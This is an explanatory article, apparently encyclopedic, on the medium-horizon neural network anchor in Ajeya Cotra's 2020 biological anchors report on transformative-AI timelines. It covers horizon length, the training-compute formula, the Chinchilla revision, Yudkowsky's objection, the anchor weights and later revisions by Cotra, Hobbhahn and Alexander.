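# The medium-horizon neural network anchor in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

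## What the medium-horizon anchor claims

The medium-horizon neural network anchor is a hypothesis about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as one of six such hypotheses for forecasting when TAI might arrive. It assumes a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a human brain and learns tasks whose feedback takes minutes to days to arrive. Cotra gave it 30% of the weight in her forecast, more than any other hypothesis.

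Cotra posted the report as a draft in September 2020. In the covering post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the numbers were still changing and that the conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she described the report as a legible and somewhat conservative argument based on a brute-force way of training AI.

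### The question and the six anchors

Cotra asks in what year an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single model that would bring about TAI once people ran many copies of it. In a May 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, she said that TAI would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. TAI might come by another route, such as a collection of specialised programs, but for a single big model one can at least try to estimate the computation needed. Cotra uses the anchors to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and separately estimates when somebody could afford it.

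A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters (the numbers, billions of them in a large network, that determine its behaviour) until it performs well. Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so Cotra looked to biology for quantities that might approximate the training compute one would need. The notation 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

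The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and about age 32, roughly 1e24 FLOP before Cotra's adjustments. The evolution anchor starts from all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at a brain's rate of computation, has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million), and gets feedback as slowly as once per animal generation. The three neural network anchors assume a network of ordinary design and roughly brain-scale computation, but differ in how long feedback takes. Feedback arrives within about 15 minutes in the short-horizon anchor, after minutes to days in the medium-horizon anchor, and after a couple of weeks to a few decades in the long-horizon anchor.

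All three neural network anchors assume that a model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. Rohin Shah, summarising the draft for the Alignment Newsletter, identified this as its key assumption. The anchors differ only in horizon, and Cotra's median estimate of training compute ranges from about 1e31 FLOP for the short horizon to about 1e38 FLOP for the long one.

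### What a horizon is

Computers can run at different speeds, so Cotra measures a model's experience by data instead of by the clock. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. In an example of hers quoted by Epoch AI, a research group that published a summary of the report, people read non-technical prose at about three or four words per second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that performs a thousand times as many FLOP per clock second as the brain, and reads three or four thousand words in that second, still performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does. Cotra imagines training in which a few subjective years take a few hours by the clock.

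Effective horizon length is how much data, in subjective seconds, a model must process on average before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model helped or hurt its performance. Training consists of many such changes, so a longer horizon means that training requires more data.

Training a model takes more computation when the model has to run longer before it is clear whether a change to its parameters helped. When a model is learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, the effect of a change is visible within a second or two. A model learning to run a company might set prices, hire a sales manager and drop a product line, and the accounts that show whether the change helped would come out a year later. If each model needed a million such tests, a number chosen purely for illustration, the pole model would need 23 days of subjective experience at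 two seconds per test, and the company model would need a million years. Two models of the same size perform the same number of operations per subjective second, so training the company model would take about sixteen million times as much computation if it were the same size as the pole model.

Slow consequences are only one reason for a long horizon. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post from AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's fuller list, which also includes sparse signals of true success, misleading proxies for it, outcomes that depend on chance, and situations that are rare but very important. She explained horizon length to Filan more simply, as a question of what counts as one data point. It could be a single word that a language model tries to predict, a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a college mathematics problem before checking the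 answers at the back of the book. At the longest, it could be an animal's whole life, with reproduction as the only measure of success.

Cotra's definition of a horizon differs from the "time horizons" that the evaluation group METR later published, as AI Futures Project acknowledges. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a finished AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Cotra's horizon is a property of the training problem, so a model could learn entirely from one-word predictions and still complete tasks that take a person an hour.

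### Horizon and noise

Filan asked whether this was the same as noise in the gradient. The gradient is the direction in which training moves the parameters, and it is noisy because any one example gives only a rough estimate of the best direction. Cotra agreed that the two were related, then used two examples to show how they differ.

The first uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Suppose the trainers give the model feedback on a random half of its guesses, or on only one in a hundred. The model now needs many more photographs to learn the same thing. But no guess depends on the one before it, so a computer can process the extra photographs in parallel and average out the noise. A model learning to make coffee, by contrast, has to walk to the kitchen, put on the pot, wait for it to boil and pour, in that order, before it gets any feedback. Even if that feedback is perfectly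 clear, the model has to complete the whole sequence to get it. Extra hardware can run many sequences in parallel, but it cannot remove the steps within each one. To give feedback sooner, the trainers have to invent a proxy reward, such as a point for reaching the kitchen.

A FLOP adds the same amount to total compute whether it runs in series or in parallel, so Filan asked why the estimate should treat horizon separately from noise. Cotra answered that she estimates data needs by extrapolating trends across existing models. She was willing to assume that the tasks behind those trends are about as noisy as future tasks will be, but less willing to assume that their horizons are as long, because horizons had been growing. In the interview, she said the Atari systems of 2015 used discount rates (settings for how much later rewards count) that reached only about seven seconds ahead, whereas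 by 2020 the systems for StarCraft and the team game Dota reached five to ten minutes ahead. Her report puts the Dota system's horizon closer to two minutes, which makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it. Because of this growth, her compute formula has a separate multiplier for horizon but not for noise. The report separates the two less cleanly than she did in the interview, because its definition of horizon includes noisy signals and chance outcomes among the things that lengthen it.

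### From 17 minutes to 12 days

Cotra thought the horizon could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale.

| Anchor | Subjective seconds | Everyday units | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1e3 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
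| Medium horizon | 1e3 to 1e6 | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours |
| Long horizon | 1e6 to 1e9 | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year |

Within each band the distribution is log-uniform, so every tenfold range is equally likely. The table's lower end for the long band differs from the report, which gives 8.8 hours. That figure must be a mistake. It is the median of the medium band, and it contradicts Cotra's statement that all three bands span a factor of a thousand. A log-uniform band starting there would also have a median of about two months, but she gives a year. Epoch AI gives the bound as 1e6 seconds.

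"Minutes to days" is a safer description of the medium horizon than "minutes to hours", which people often use. About 65% of the probability lies below one day, and the rest lies between one day and twelve. The longer horizons matter more than their share of the probability suggests, because compute rises in proportion to horizon. The median of the band is under nine hours, but the arithmetic mean is about 40, and horizons longer than a day supply roughly nine-tenths of that mean.

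The full hypothesis is that researchers could produce a transformative model by training a network that uses roughly as much computation as the brain and has as many parameters as 2020 architectures would have at that size. It would train on problems where the average lesson takes between 17 minutes and 12 days of subjective experience.

Cotra describes medium-horizon training in less detail than short- or long-horizon training. Her short-horizon example is a language model that imitates transcripts of customer-service calls and then improves using people's ratings of its replies. Her long-horizon example is a group of agents that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years at a stretch. For medium horizons, readers have to infer the training from jobs whose natural horizon, she suggests, may be several hours or days. For example, a venture capitalist studies an unfamiliar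 company and decides whether to invest, and lawyers, doctors and security consultants advise on a new problem by a deadline. It may take years to learn whether the investment paid off, but the model need not run during that time, and Cotra expects the environment to need much less computation than the model.

She also gives an example that falls inside the band, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person can. Assuming a horizon of one subjective hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, she estimates that training would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. She thought the cost explained why nobody had done it yet.

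### Why slow feedback might be necessary

Next-word prediction has a horizon of about one token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model guesses the next token and is checked against the text within a fraction of a subjective second. Cotra expected short-horizon methods, with some human ratings added, to automate or make far more efficient over 5% of economically valuable labour, including customer calls, routine code and scheduling. The claim that TAI would need training with a longer horizon therefore requires an argument.

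Cotra's argument begins with how much practice neural networks need. Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota system played 7,000 of Dota. The language model GPT-3 read about 3,000 years' worth of text. A model that transformed the economy would have to learn new jobs as it encountered them, or master a research field faster than people could teach it, and could hardly train for millennia on each. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, had not become dramatically more data-efficient over decades of use. Cotra therefore guessed that researchers would use it to train a model that had its own, faster way of learning, an approach known as meta-learning.

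This step lengthens the horizon because testing whether a small change has made a model a better learner requires letting the model learn something, and useful skills take people hours, weeks or longer to acquire. Natural selection, which Cotra credits with the human talent for learning, got feedback once a generation. Her "naive" starting point was therefore a horizon of months or years.

That argument supports the long anchor. Cotra gives several reasons to discount it, which lead to the medium anchor. A model can imitate experts, or learn from ratings by people who know which actions have good results later, much as children brush their teeth for their parents' approval. Skills may carry over from short problems to long ones, just as a model that had truly learned addition could add numbers longer than any it had practised on. Long tasks may also break into short ones. Holden Karnofsky's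 *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a model that learns to write a good next sentence for a half-finished essay and can then produce a whole essay by repeating that step. Karnofsky says it is crucial whether the hardest work can be divided this way, and the technical reviewers found this part of the framework the most contentious.

How far the discounts go depends partly on averaging. If 99% of a model's training data brought feedback within seconds and 1% consisted of year-long tasks, the average horizon would still exceed three and a half days, well within the medium band. Cotra also tried a scheme with ten horizons, each ten times the last, from one second to a billion seconds. A share q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on. The average is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. The medium band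 corresponds to values of q between about 0.55 and just under 0.8, but she had no evidence that would place q there. Apart from the episodic jobs, nothing in her argument favors hours or days in particular, and the medium anchor is the middle of a range within which she could not choose.

She told Filan that an experiment would help her choose. It would involve building enough levels of a puzzle game to train a model, where a good player needs an hour to solve a level and gets no score along the way, and measuring how much compute the training takes. If it took much less than a horizon of 30 minutes or an hour implies, she would put much more weight on everything behaving like the short-horizon case.

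## How the compute estimate is built

Cotra estimates training compute by multiplying what a model costs to run by the amount of experience it needs:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so F × H is the number of FLOP per data point. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points, where K and α are constants that describe how the data needs of existing models grow with their size.

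The short, medium and long anchors share every input except H. The formula has no term for the computation used to run the training environment. That computation is negligible for text, code or video, and Cotra believed that a video game's engine and the agent playing it used roughly similar amounts. Even if the environment used as much computation as the model, the total would only double, which matters little when some of the other inputs could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

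### From the brain to F

F starts from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) how much computing power would match the human brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, he concluded that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. He gave a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP per second is needed, and he warned that the science is far from settled.

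One of the four methods estimates compute from the brain's mechanisms, and Cotra repeats its basic quantities. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second, giving about 1e13 to 2e15 signals per second. An estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second is therefore towards the top of the range if reproducing a signal takes one FLOP, and near the bottom if it takes a hundred.

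Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, to 1e16, because she doubted that the network designs of 2020 were as efficient as the brain. She relied on a brief comparison by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation as their natural counterparts. Cotra considered a brain's FLOP per second somewhat like energy consumption, and her factor of ten is at the low end of Christiano's range. She allowed for about three orders of magnitude of error in either direction.

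This adjustment raises the final estimate by much more than a factor of ten, because a model that performs more FLOP per second also has more parameters, and training more parameters takes more data. With α at 0.8, a tenfold increase in F multiplies training compute by about 63.

### From F to the number of parameters

Cotra derives P from F using the number of FLOP a network performs per parameter each time it processes an input (a forward pass). In the usual designs, this ratio is between 1 and 100, and it stays about the same as a design grows.

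Cotra then estimates that a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second. Synapses fire at roughly the low end of this range. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, so a language model handling one token per pass would need a few passes a second to match them. Human reaction times run from about 250 milliseconds down to 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players, and matching those would require four to ten passes a second.

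Multiplying the two ranges gives between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra favoured the higher ratios because researchers would try to keep the parameter count low, which would also keep the data requirement low. She divided F by about 30, which gives roughly 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

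The ratio of computation to parameters is based on the networks of 2020, and Cotra names designs that depart from it. The chess computer Deep Blue did a great deal of calculation with few learned parameters. Mixture-of-experts models such as Google's GShard do less computation per parameter, because they use only a fraction of their parameters on each pass.

### From parameters to data

Cotra's central value for α is 0.8. She based it on theory and on the scaling laws available in 2020, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of training networks of different sizes. At 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.

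The value of K appears in the video game example, where Cotra multiplies 3,600 seconds by 1e11 FLOP per second and by 1700 × 1e11^0.8 data points, and gives the answer as 2e25 FLOP. The product is actually about 4e26. She seems to have put the model's FLOP per second where its parameter count should go. Using the 3e9 parameters she had given this model instead, the answer is 2.3e25, so her stated result fits a K of 1,700.

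For a model with 3e14 parameters, the same constants give 1700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 data points. That is roughly two per parameter, compared with about 22 for the video game model. Because α is below 1, the amount of data per parameter falls as models get larger.

### A worked example

The logarithmic midpoint of the medium-horizon band is 3.2e4 seconds, or 8.8 hours. At an F of 1e16, one data point requires 3.2e20 FLOP, so training on 6.5e14 data points requires about 2e35 FLOP. During training, the model would accumulate about 650 billion subjective years of experience, more than a million times as much as AlphaStar did.

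Cotra's reported median for the medium anchor is 3e34 FLOP, about a seventh of this product. The one adjustment she describes making to her distributions cannot explain the difference, because it reduces the probability of low values, which can only raise the median. She ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP, about what AlphaStar took to train, and gave less probability to those between 1e23 and 1e27, because some company would probably have built a transformative model already if so little compute were enough. The adjustment also removed less than 5% of the medium anchor's probability.

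A smaller K in her computer model would explain the gap. The genome anchor can be used to check this because it has the same formula, with 7.5e8 parameters and a horizon of around five years. With a K of 1,700, the formula gives about 4e34 FLOP for the genome anchor, roughly twelve times Cotra's reported median of 3e33. A K of about 200 brings both anchors within a factor of 1.5 of their reported medians. For the medium anchor, that K implies roughly 8e13 data points, or one for every four parameters.

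The disagreement over K shifts every horizon by the same factor, so it leaves the effect of H unchanged:

| Horizon | FLOP with K = 1,700 | FLOP with K = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e3 seconds (17 minutes) | 6.5e33 | 8e32 |
| 3.2e4 seconds (8.8 hours) | 2e35 | 2.4e34 |
| 1e6 seconds (12 days) | 6.5e36 | 8e35 |

The compute estimate is a thousand times larger at the top of the band than at the bottom, with the same model and the same number of data points. The figures in the table are products of central values. Cotra's full distribution for the medium anchor is much wider than the table's range because F, P, K and α are also uncertain.

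The medians of the three network anchors should also be a factor of a thousand apart, since their median horizons are. Cotra's figures for the short, medium and long anchors are 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38, which are about 3,000 times apart. Epoch AI gives 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, which are about 300 times apart. Rounding probably explains both sets. If the underlying medians were near 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37, they would be spaced as the formula requires, and the short and long ones would each fall about halfway between two powers of ten on a log scale, so they could be rounded up or down.

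### The Chinchilla revision

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that α should be 1. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should get twice the tokens. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on four times as much data, and it did better across a wide range of tests.

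Putting α = 1 into Cotra's formula while leaving K at 1,700 would wrongly multiply the data requirement by almost 800, because the two values together have to match existing models. The researcher Jacob Hilton worked out the correction in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, where nostalgebraist (2022), a pseudonymous writer on language models, had shared the DeepMind paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* under its own title. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, changing the exponent from 0.8 to 1 raises its training compute tenfold.

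Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters gives a similar result. The model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 3e14 parameters would need 6e15 data points, and training it at the middle of the medium-horizon band would take about 2e36 FLOP. That is ten times the product with a K of 1,700 and about sixty times Cotra's reported median.

A discovery about how to train models more efficiently therefore raises the estimate. nostalgebraist found this weird and traced it to the framework's fixed model size. Cotra asks when developers can train a network that takes as much compute to run as a brain, however capable smaller networks may be by then.

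Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result should bring TAI closer. He reasoned that if developers can now reach any given level of performance with less compute, the estimate of how many parameters TAI needs should come down. When α is 1 and F stays in proportion to P, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a model about a third of the size needs a tenth as much training compute. That would cancel the increase Hilton calculated. For comparison, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher at a quarter of its size.

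That comparison is limited. Gopher was too large for the amount of data it had, so DeepMind could get better results with a smaller model. Cotra's 3e14 comes from the brain, not from a compute budget, and the experiment didn't measure how small a network could be and still do a scientist's work. Hilton also doubted that the paper represented several years' more progress than expected, and thought the effect Kokotajlo described was much smaller than the one in his own calculation. After remembering that Cotra had already given substantial weight to exponents of 1 and above, nostalgebraist decided that the news mattered less than it had first seemed.

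I take the lasting lesson to be about P.

A scaling law describes how to divide a compute budget between network size and data, but not how large a network must be to do a particular job. The estimate still relies entirely on the comparison with the brain for that number.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected that comparison in December 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI must arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that we can't infer an AI's power needs from the brain's. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of operations per second, because an AI would run a different algorithm from the brain's, and the amount of computation one algorithm uses is weak evidence of how much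 another needs.

Yudkowsky also offered a test, which Scott Alexander reproduces in *Biological Anchors*, his review of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. If better algorithms only halve the required compute every few years, then researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yet in 2006 researchers were only beginning to publish ways of getting deep networks to train at all. He argues that a missing idea can make a task infeasible even with a modest multiple of the compute.

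By Cotra's own figures, the learning algorithm can make a large difference to the compute required. She estimates that a person reaches peak productivity after about 1e24 FLOP of brain activity, whereas the medium anchor's median is 3e34 FLOP. The two learners differ only tenfold in operations per second, but the artificial one needs thirty billion times as much computation in total. The comparison is not entirely fair, because evolution may have done some of the person's learning in advance. Still, with a gap that large, it seems unlikely that running speed alone determines training compute. Cotra defends her figure as an estimate of what training would take with 2020 methods, and she allows separately for later improvements.

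The objection could lower the estimate substantially. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what a human-level system needs to run, and adjusts Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate modestly downward. If F were a tenth of the brain's figure instead of ten times it, with the ratio of F to P unchanged and α at 0.8, the training estimate would fall by a factor of about 4,000, which is more than the width of the medium band.

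Holden Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky later that month. He sees the framework as a tool for informing views about timelines, not a complete method for producing them, and thinks Cotra intended it that way. On this reading, the anchors help set bounds. TAI may well come from a cleverer method that uses far less compute, and the estimates indicate roughly when brute force could become an alternative. Yudkowsky had also compared the report to earlier failed forecasts that started from biology, but Karnofsky didn't think the comparison undermined it much.

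On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky identifies two conclusions that depend on fewer of the report's assumptions. The first is that models comparable in size to the human brain were likely to appear within a decade or so. The second is that if models kept growing and becoming more efficient at the rates Cotra estimated, even the training runs of the long-horizon and evolution anchors would probably become affordable this century.

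This is a good defence of the high estimates but a weaker one of the medium anchor. An upper bound should err on the high side, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors are deliberately set high. Cotra presents the medium anchor as a hypothesis about the minimum compute needed with 2020 methods. Anyone who puts that minimum near 3e34 FLOP has to accept both that a network needs roughly the brain's rate of computation and that it needs hours of experience for each unit of feedback.

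## What weight it received and what dates followed

To combine six anchors into one forecast, Cotra gave each a probability of being the right guide to the minimum compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She started with the anchors that require the most compute. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. She then chose weights for the four anchors that require the least compute, and gave the long-horizon and evolution anchors the weights needed to bring the running total to 80% and then 90%.

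| Anchor | Weight | Running total | Median FLOP, 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | 1e28 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% | 1e31 |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | 3e33 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% | 1e38 |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | 1e41 |
| More than any anchor | 10% | 100% | none given |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%. This is a mistake, because Cotra says the three anchors that require the least compute total 35%, which fits only the figures in the table.

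She warned that the split between anchors depends on intuitions that vary between people. She could see how someone might put the 80% figure closer to a third, in which case the median would lie beyond the long-horizon anchor.

Cotra considered the medium anchor the most likely for two reasons. First, a model trained on feedback that takes hours or days should be able to do much more consequential work than one trained on feedback that takes seconds or minutes. Second, shortcuts such as human feedback would have to shorten her "naive" horizon of months or years by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to reach the medium band, but by a factor of 100,000 to a million to reach the short band, which she found less plausible.

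The second reason is that someone who started from next-word prediction and asked how much longer the horizon had to be would reach the short band first. Several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute, and this was part of why she gave the short horizon a weight of 20%.

### Why the medium anchor set the median

The three anchors with lower compute estimates than the medium-horizon anchor together receive 35% of the probability. The long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that more compute is needed than any anchor suggests also add up to 35%. If the anchors' distributions did not overlap, the median of the whole forecast would therefore equal the medium-horizon anchor's own median of 3e34 FLOP.

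The real distributions are wide and overlap, so some of the short-horizon probability lies above that point and some of the long-horizon probability lies below it. But the ranking shows that a modest change of weights would have little effect. Moving 15 points from the medium anchor to the short one would lower the halfway point only to the edge of the genome anchor, whose median is a tenth of the medium anchor's. Lowering it into the short-horizon block would require putting more than half of the probability on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together, twice what Cotra gave them.

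### From FLOP to dates

Cotra derived her dates by comparing, for each year, the compute that training would require with the compute that the largest project could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the medium anchor's requirement every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction in total. The short-horizon requirement halves every three years and can fall at most a hundredfold, while the long-horizon requirement halves every two years and can fall at most ten-thousandfold. Allowing larger reductions for the anchors that require more compute brings their dates closer to those of the anchors that require less.

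The compute a project can afford is the FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars it spends. Cotra started from 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and, as Epoch AI summarises, assumed the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. She assumed spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which would grow by 3% a year.

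These figures give a rough date for the medium anchor alone. In 2025 a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP, so the largest run is 4e26 FLOP. If US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches its ceiling of roughly $400 billion in about 2042. By then a dollar buys about 5e19 FLOP, and the largest run is 2e31 FLOP. If algorithms improve at the full rate from 2020, the requirement falls from 3e34 FLOP to its floor of 3e31 by 2040, and the largest run reaches that floor in about 2044. With no algorithmic progress, the date would be about 2066.

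Cotra's model gives a date between those two because its trends seem to flatten gradually instead of stopping at a limit. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which describes her chart of dates by anchor, says algorithmic gains run out after about 45 years, compared with 20 in the rough calculation. By its reading, every anchor except evolution reaches a 50% chance of being affordable by 2060, and evolution does so only around 2090. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander reports that discarding every anchor but the medium one barely changes the model's estimate.

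With all the anchors included, the model gives about an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She assumed that TAI will not arrive this century if it needs more compute than any anchor suggests, which capped the probability by 2100 at 90%.

Cotra also gave the most conservative and most aggressive estimates she considered plausible, which *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* collects. Her most conservative median was 2090, and her most aggressive was 2040. Her estimates of the chance of TAI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%, with a best guess of 18%. These ranges are her judgments about what a reasonable person might believe, not confidence intervals.

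### Cotra's revision and Hobbhahn's

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median for TAI to 2040. She raised the chance of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the chance by 2050 at 60%. Readers pointed out that these numbers imply an almost 4% chance of TAI arriving each year in the late 2030s, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. She replied that the boom in spending could not continue for long if it failed to produce TAI.

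Her most important change was to require less of the AI model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research work would be enough, because faster AI research would soon lead to the remaining capabilities. If people alone would need ten years to build an AI scientist, working ten times faster would cut that to one year.

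Cotra had favoured the medium horizon because of meta-learning, and this change removed much of that reason. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that models could now be trained to meta-learn without large amounts of compute. But she no longer thought the first transformative models would need this ability, because a system that wrote and tested machine learning code could stick to tasks similar to those it had practised. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor for language models scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one subjective second.

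Cotra also revised her forecast for reasons unrelated to horizons. She found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated, and she now expected profitable AI products to draw more money into research. The move from 2050 to 2040 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of horizons.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, revised the model with about two more years of data than Cotra had, and reached a median of 2036. His best-guess weights were 10% for the lifetime anchor, 24% for the short horizon, 1% for the genome, 35% for the medium horizon, 17% for the long horizon and 3% for evolution. The three anchors that require the least compute again add up to 35%, so the halfway point of the total weight still falls inside the medium anchor, slightly below its middle.

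The sixteen years he took off the median must therefore come mostly from his other changes. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, while Cotra assumed 2 to 3.5. He also assumed a model that uses about one-thirtieth as many FLOP per second, which cuts the medium anchor's requirement by a factor of about 500 under Cotra's formula with α at 0.8. His projected decline in hardware prices was slightly slower than hers.

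The weights had a larger effect in his aggressive version, which gave the short horizon 40% and the medium horizon 20%. The halfway point of those weights falls in the short-horizon anchor, and the median is 2032. In December 2023 he wrote that he had come to expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he treats separately from TAI) in 2030 or earlier.

### Which error made the forecast late

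Alexander mostly blames the growth rates. He draws on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson published that successor in 2023, and it includes a term for AI speeding up AI research. Using figures from Epoch AI, Crox found that the compute available to the largest training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms had become three times as efficient each year. Together, these rates mean that effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, not 200%. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives a median of 2030.

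Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had thought about least. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a similar point about hardware prices and spending, since she spent most of her time on the compute requirements. Her main source on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress than that because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task and was highest on hard tasks. But even without Cotra's adjustment, Hernandez and Brown's rate would have been less than half the measured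 rate on a logarithmic scale.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5, so the gap may be larger than he reports. The table below uses simple division to separate the effect of growth from the effect of the horizon. It starts from the roughly 1e23 FLOP that GPT-3 took in 2020 and shows when effective compute would reach the medium anchor's median, as well as amounts a thousand times smaller and larger, for the short and long horizons. The middle column keeps Cotra's spending and hardware trends and corrects only the rate of algorithmic progress.

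| Requirement | 2.5-fold a year | 5.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e31 (short horizon) | 2041 | 2031 | 2028 |
| 3e34 (medium horizon) | 2049 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 3e37 (long horizon) | 2056 | 2039 | 2034 |

Correcting the growth rates moves the medium-horizon date by 18 years, 14 of which come from the algorithmic rate. Replacing the medium horizon with the short one moves the date by eight years at Cotra's growth rate and three at the measured rate. The growth rates were therefore the larger error, as Alexander says, and the choice of horizon matters less when compute grows faster.

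This holds only while growth continues. In Cotra's model, once spending reaches its ceiling and algorithmic gains run out, affordable compute grows by about 36% a year and takes more than twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Under those limits, the choice of horizon could matter as much as the error in the growth rates. The measured algorithmic rate also conflicts with her limit on total progress. At a threefold gain each year, the medium anchor would reach its thousandfold limit in a little over six years, so anyone who corrects the rate also has to raise the limit.

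Alexander defends the anchors themselves by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving an answer close to that of the most plausible one. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this defence because averaging noisy measurements of the same quantity reduces the error, but averaging rival hypotheses helps only if the process that produced them was sound. It questions whether that process was sound, since nematode worms supply over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor and their nervous systems have no obvious connection to how humans evolved.

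The weights support the reply on this point. The anchors on either side of the medium one cancel because Cotra gave each side 35% of the weight, a figure she chose by judgment, so the agreement between the full model and the medium anchor alone is not independent evidence for a horizon of hours. The corrected date of 2030 isn't independent evidence either, because Alexander checks it against current opinion about when AGI will arrive, and a compute requirement ten times too high would shift it by only about a year.

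The reply also argues that some recent progress did not come from training compute. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier steps in the series were about a hundredfold. Much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer while answering, which Cotra's formula leaves out. Alexander considers this too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply agrees, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person to do the work.

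## Whether horizon length can carry the estimate

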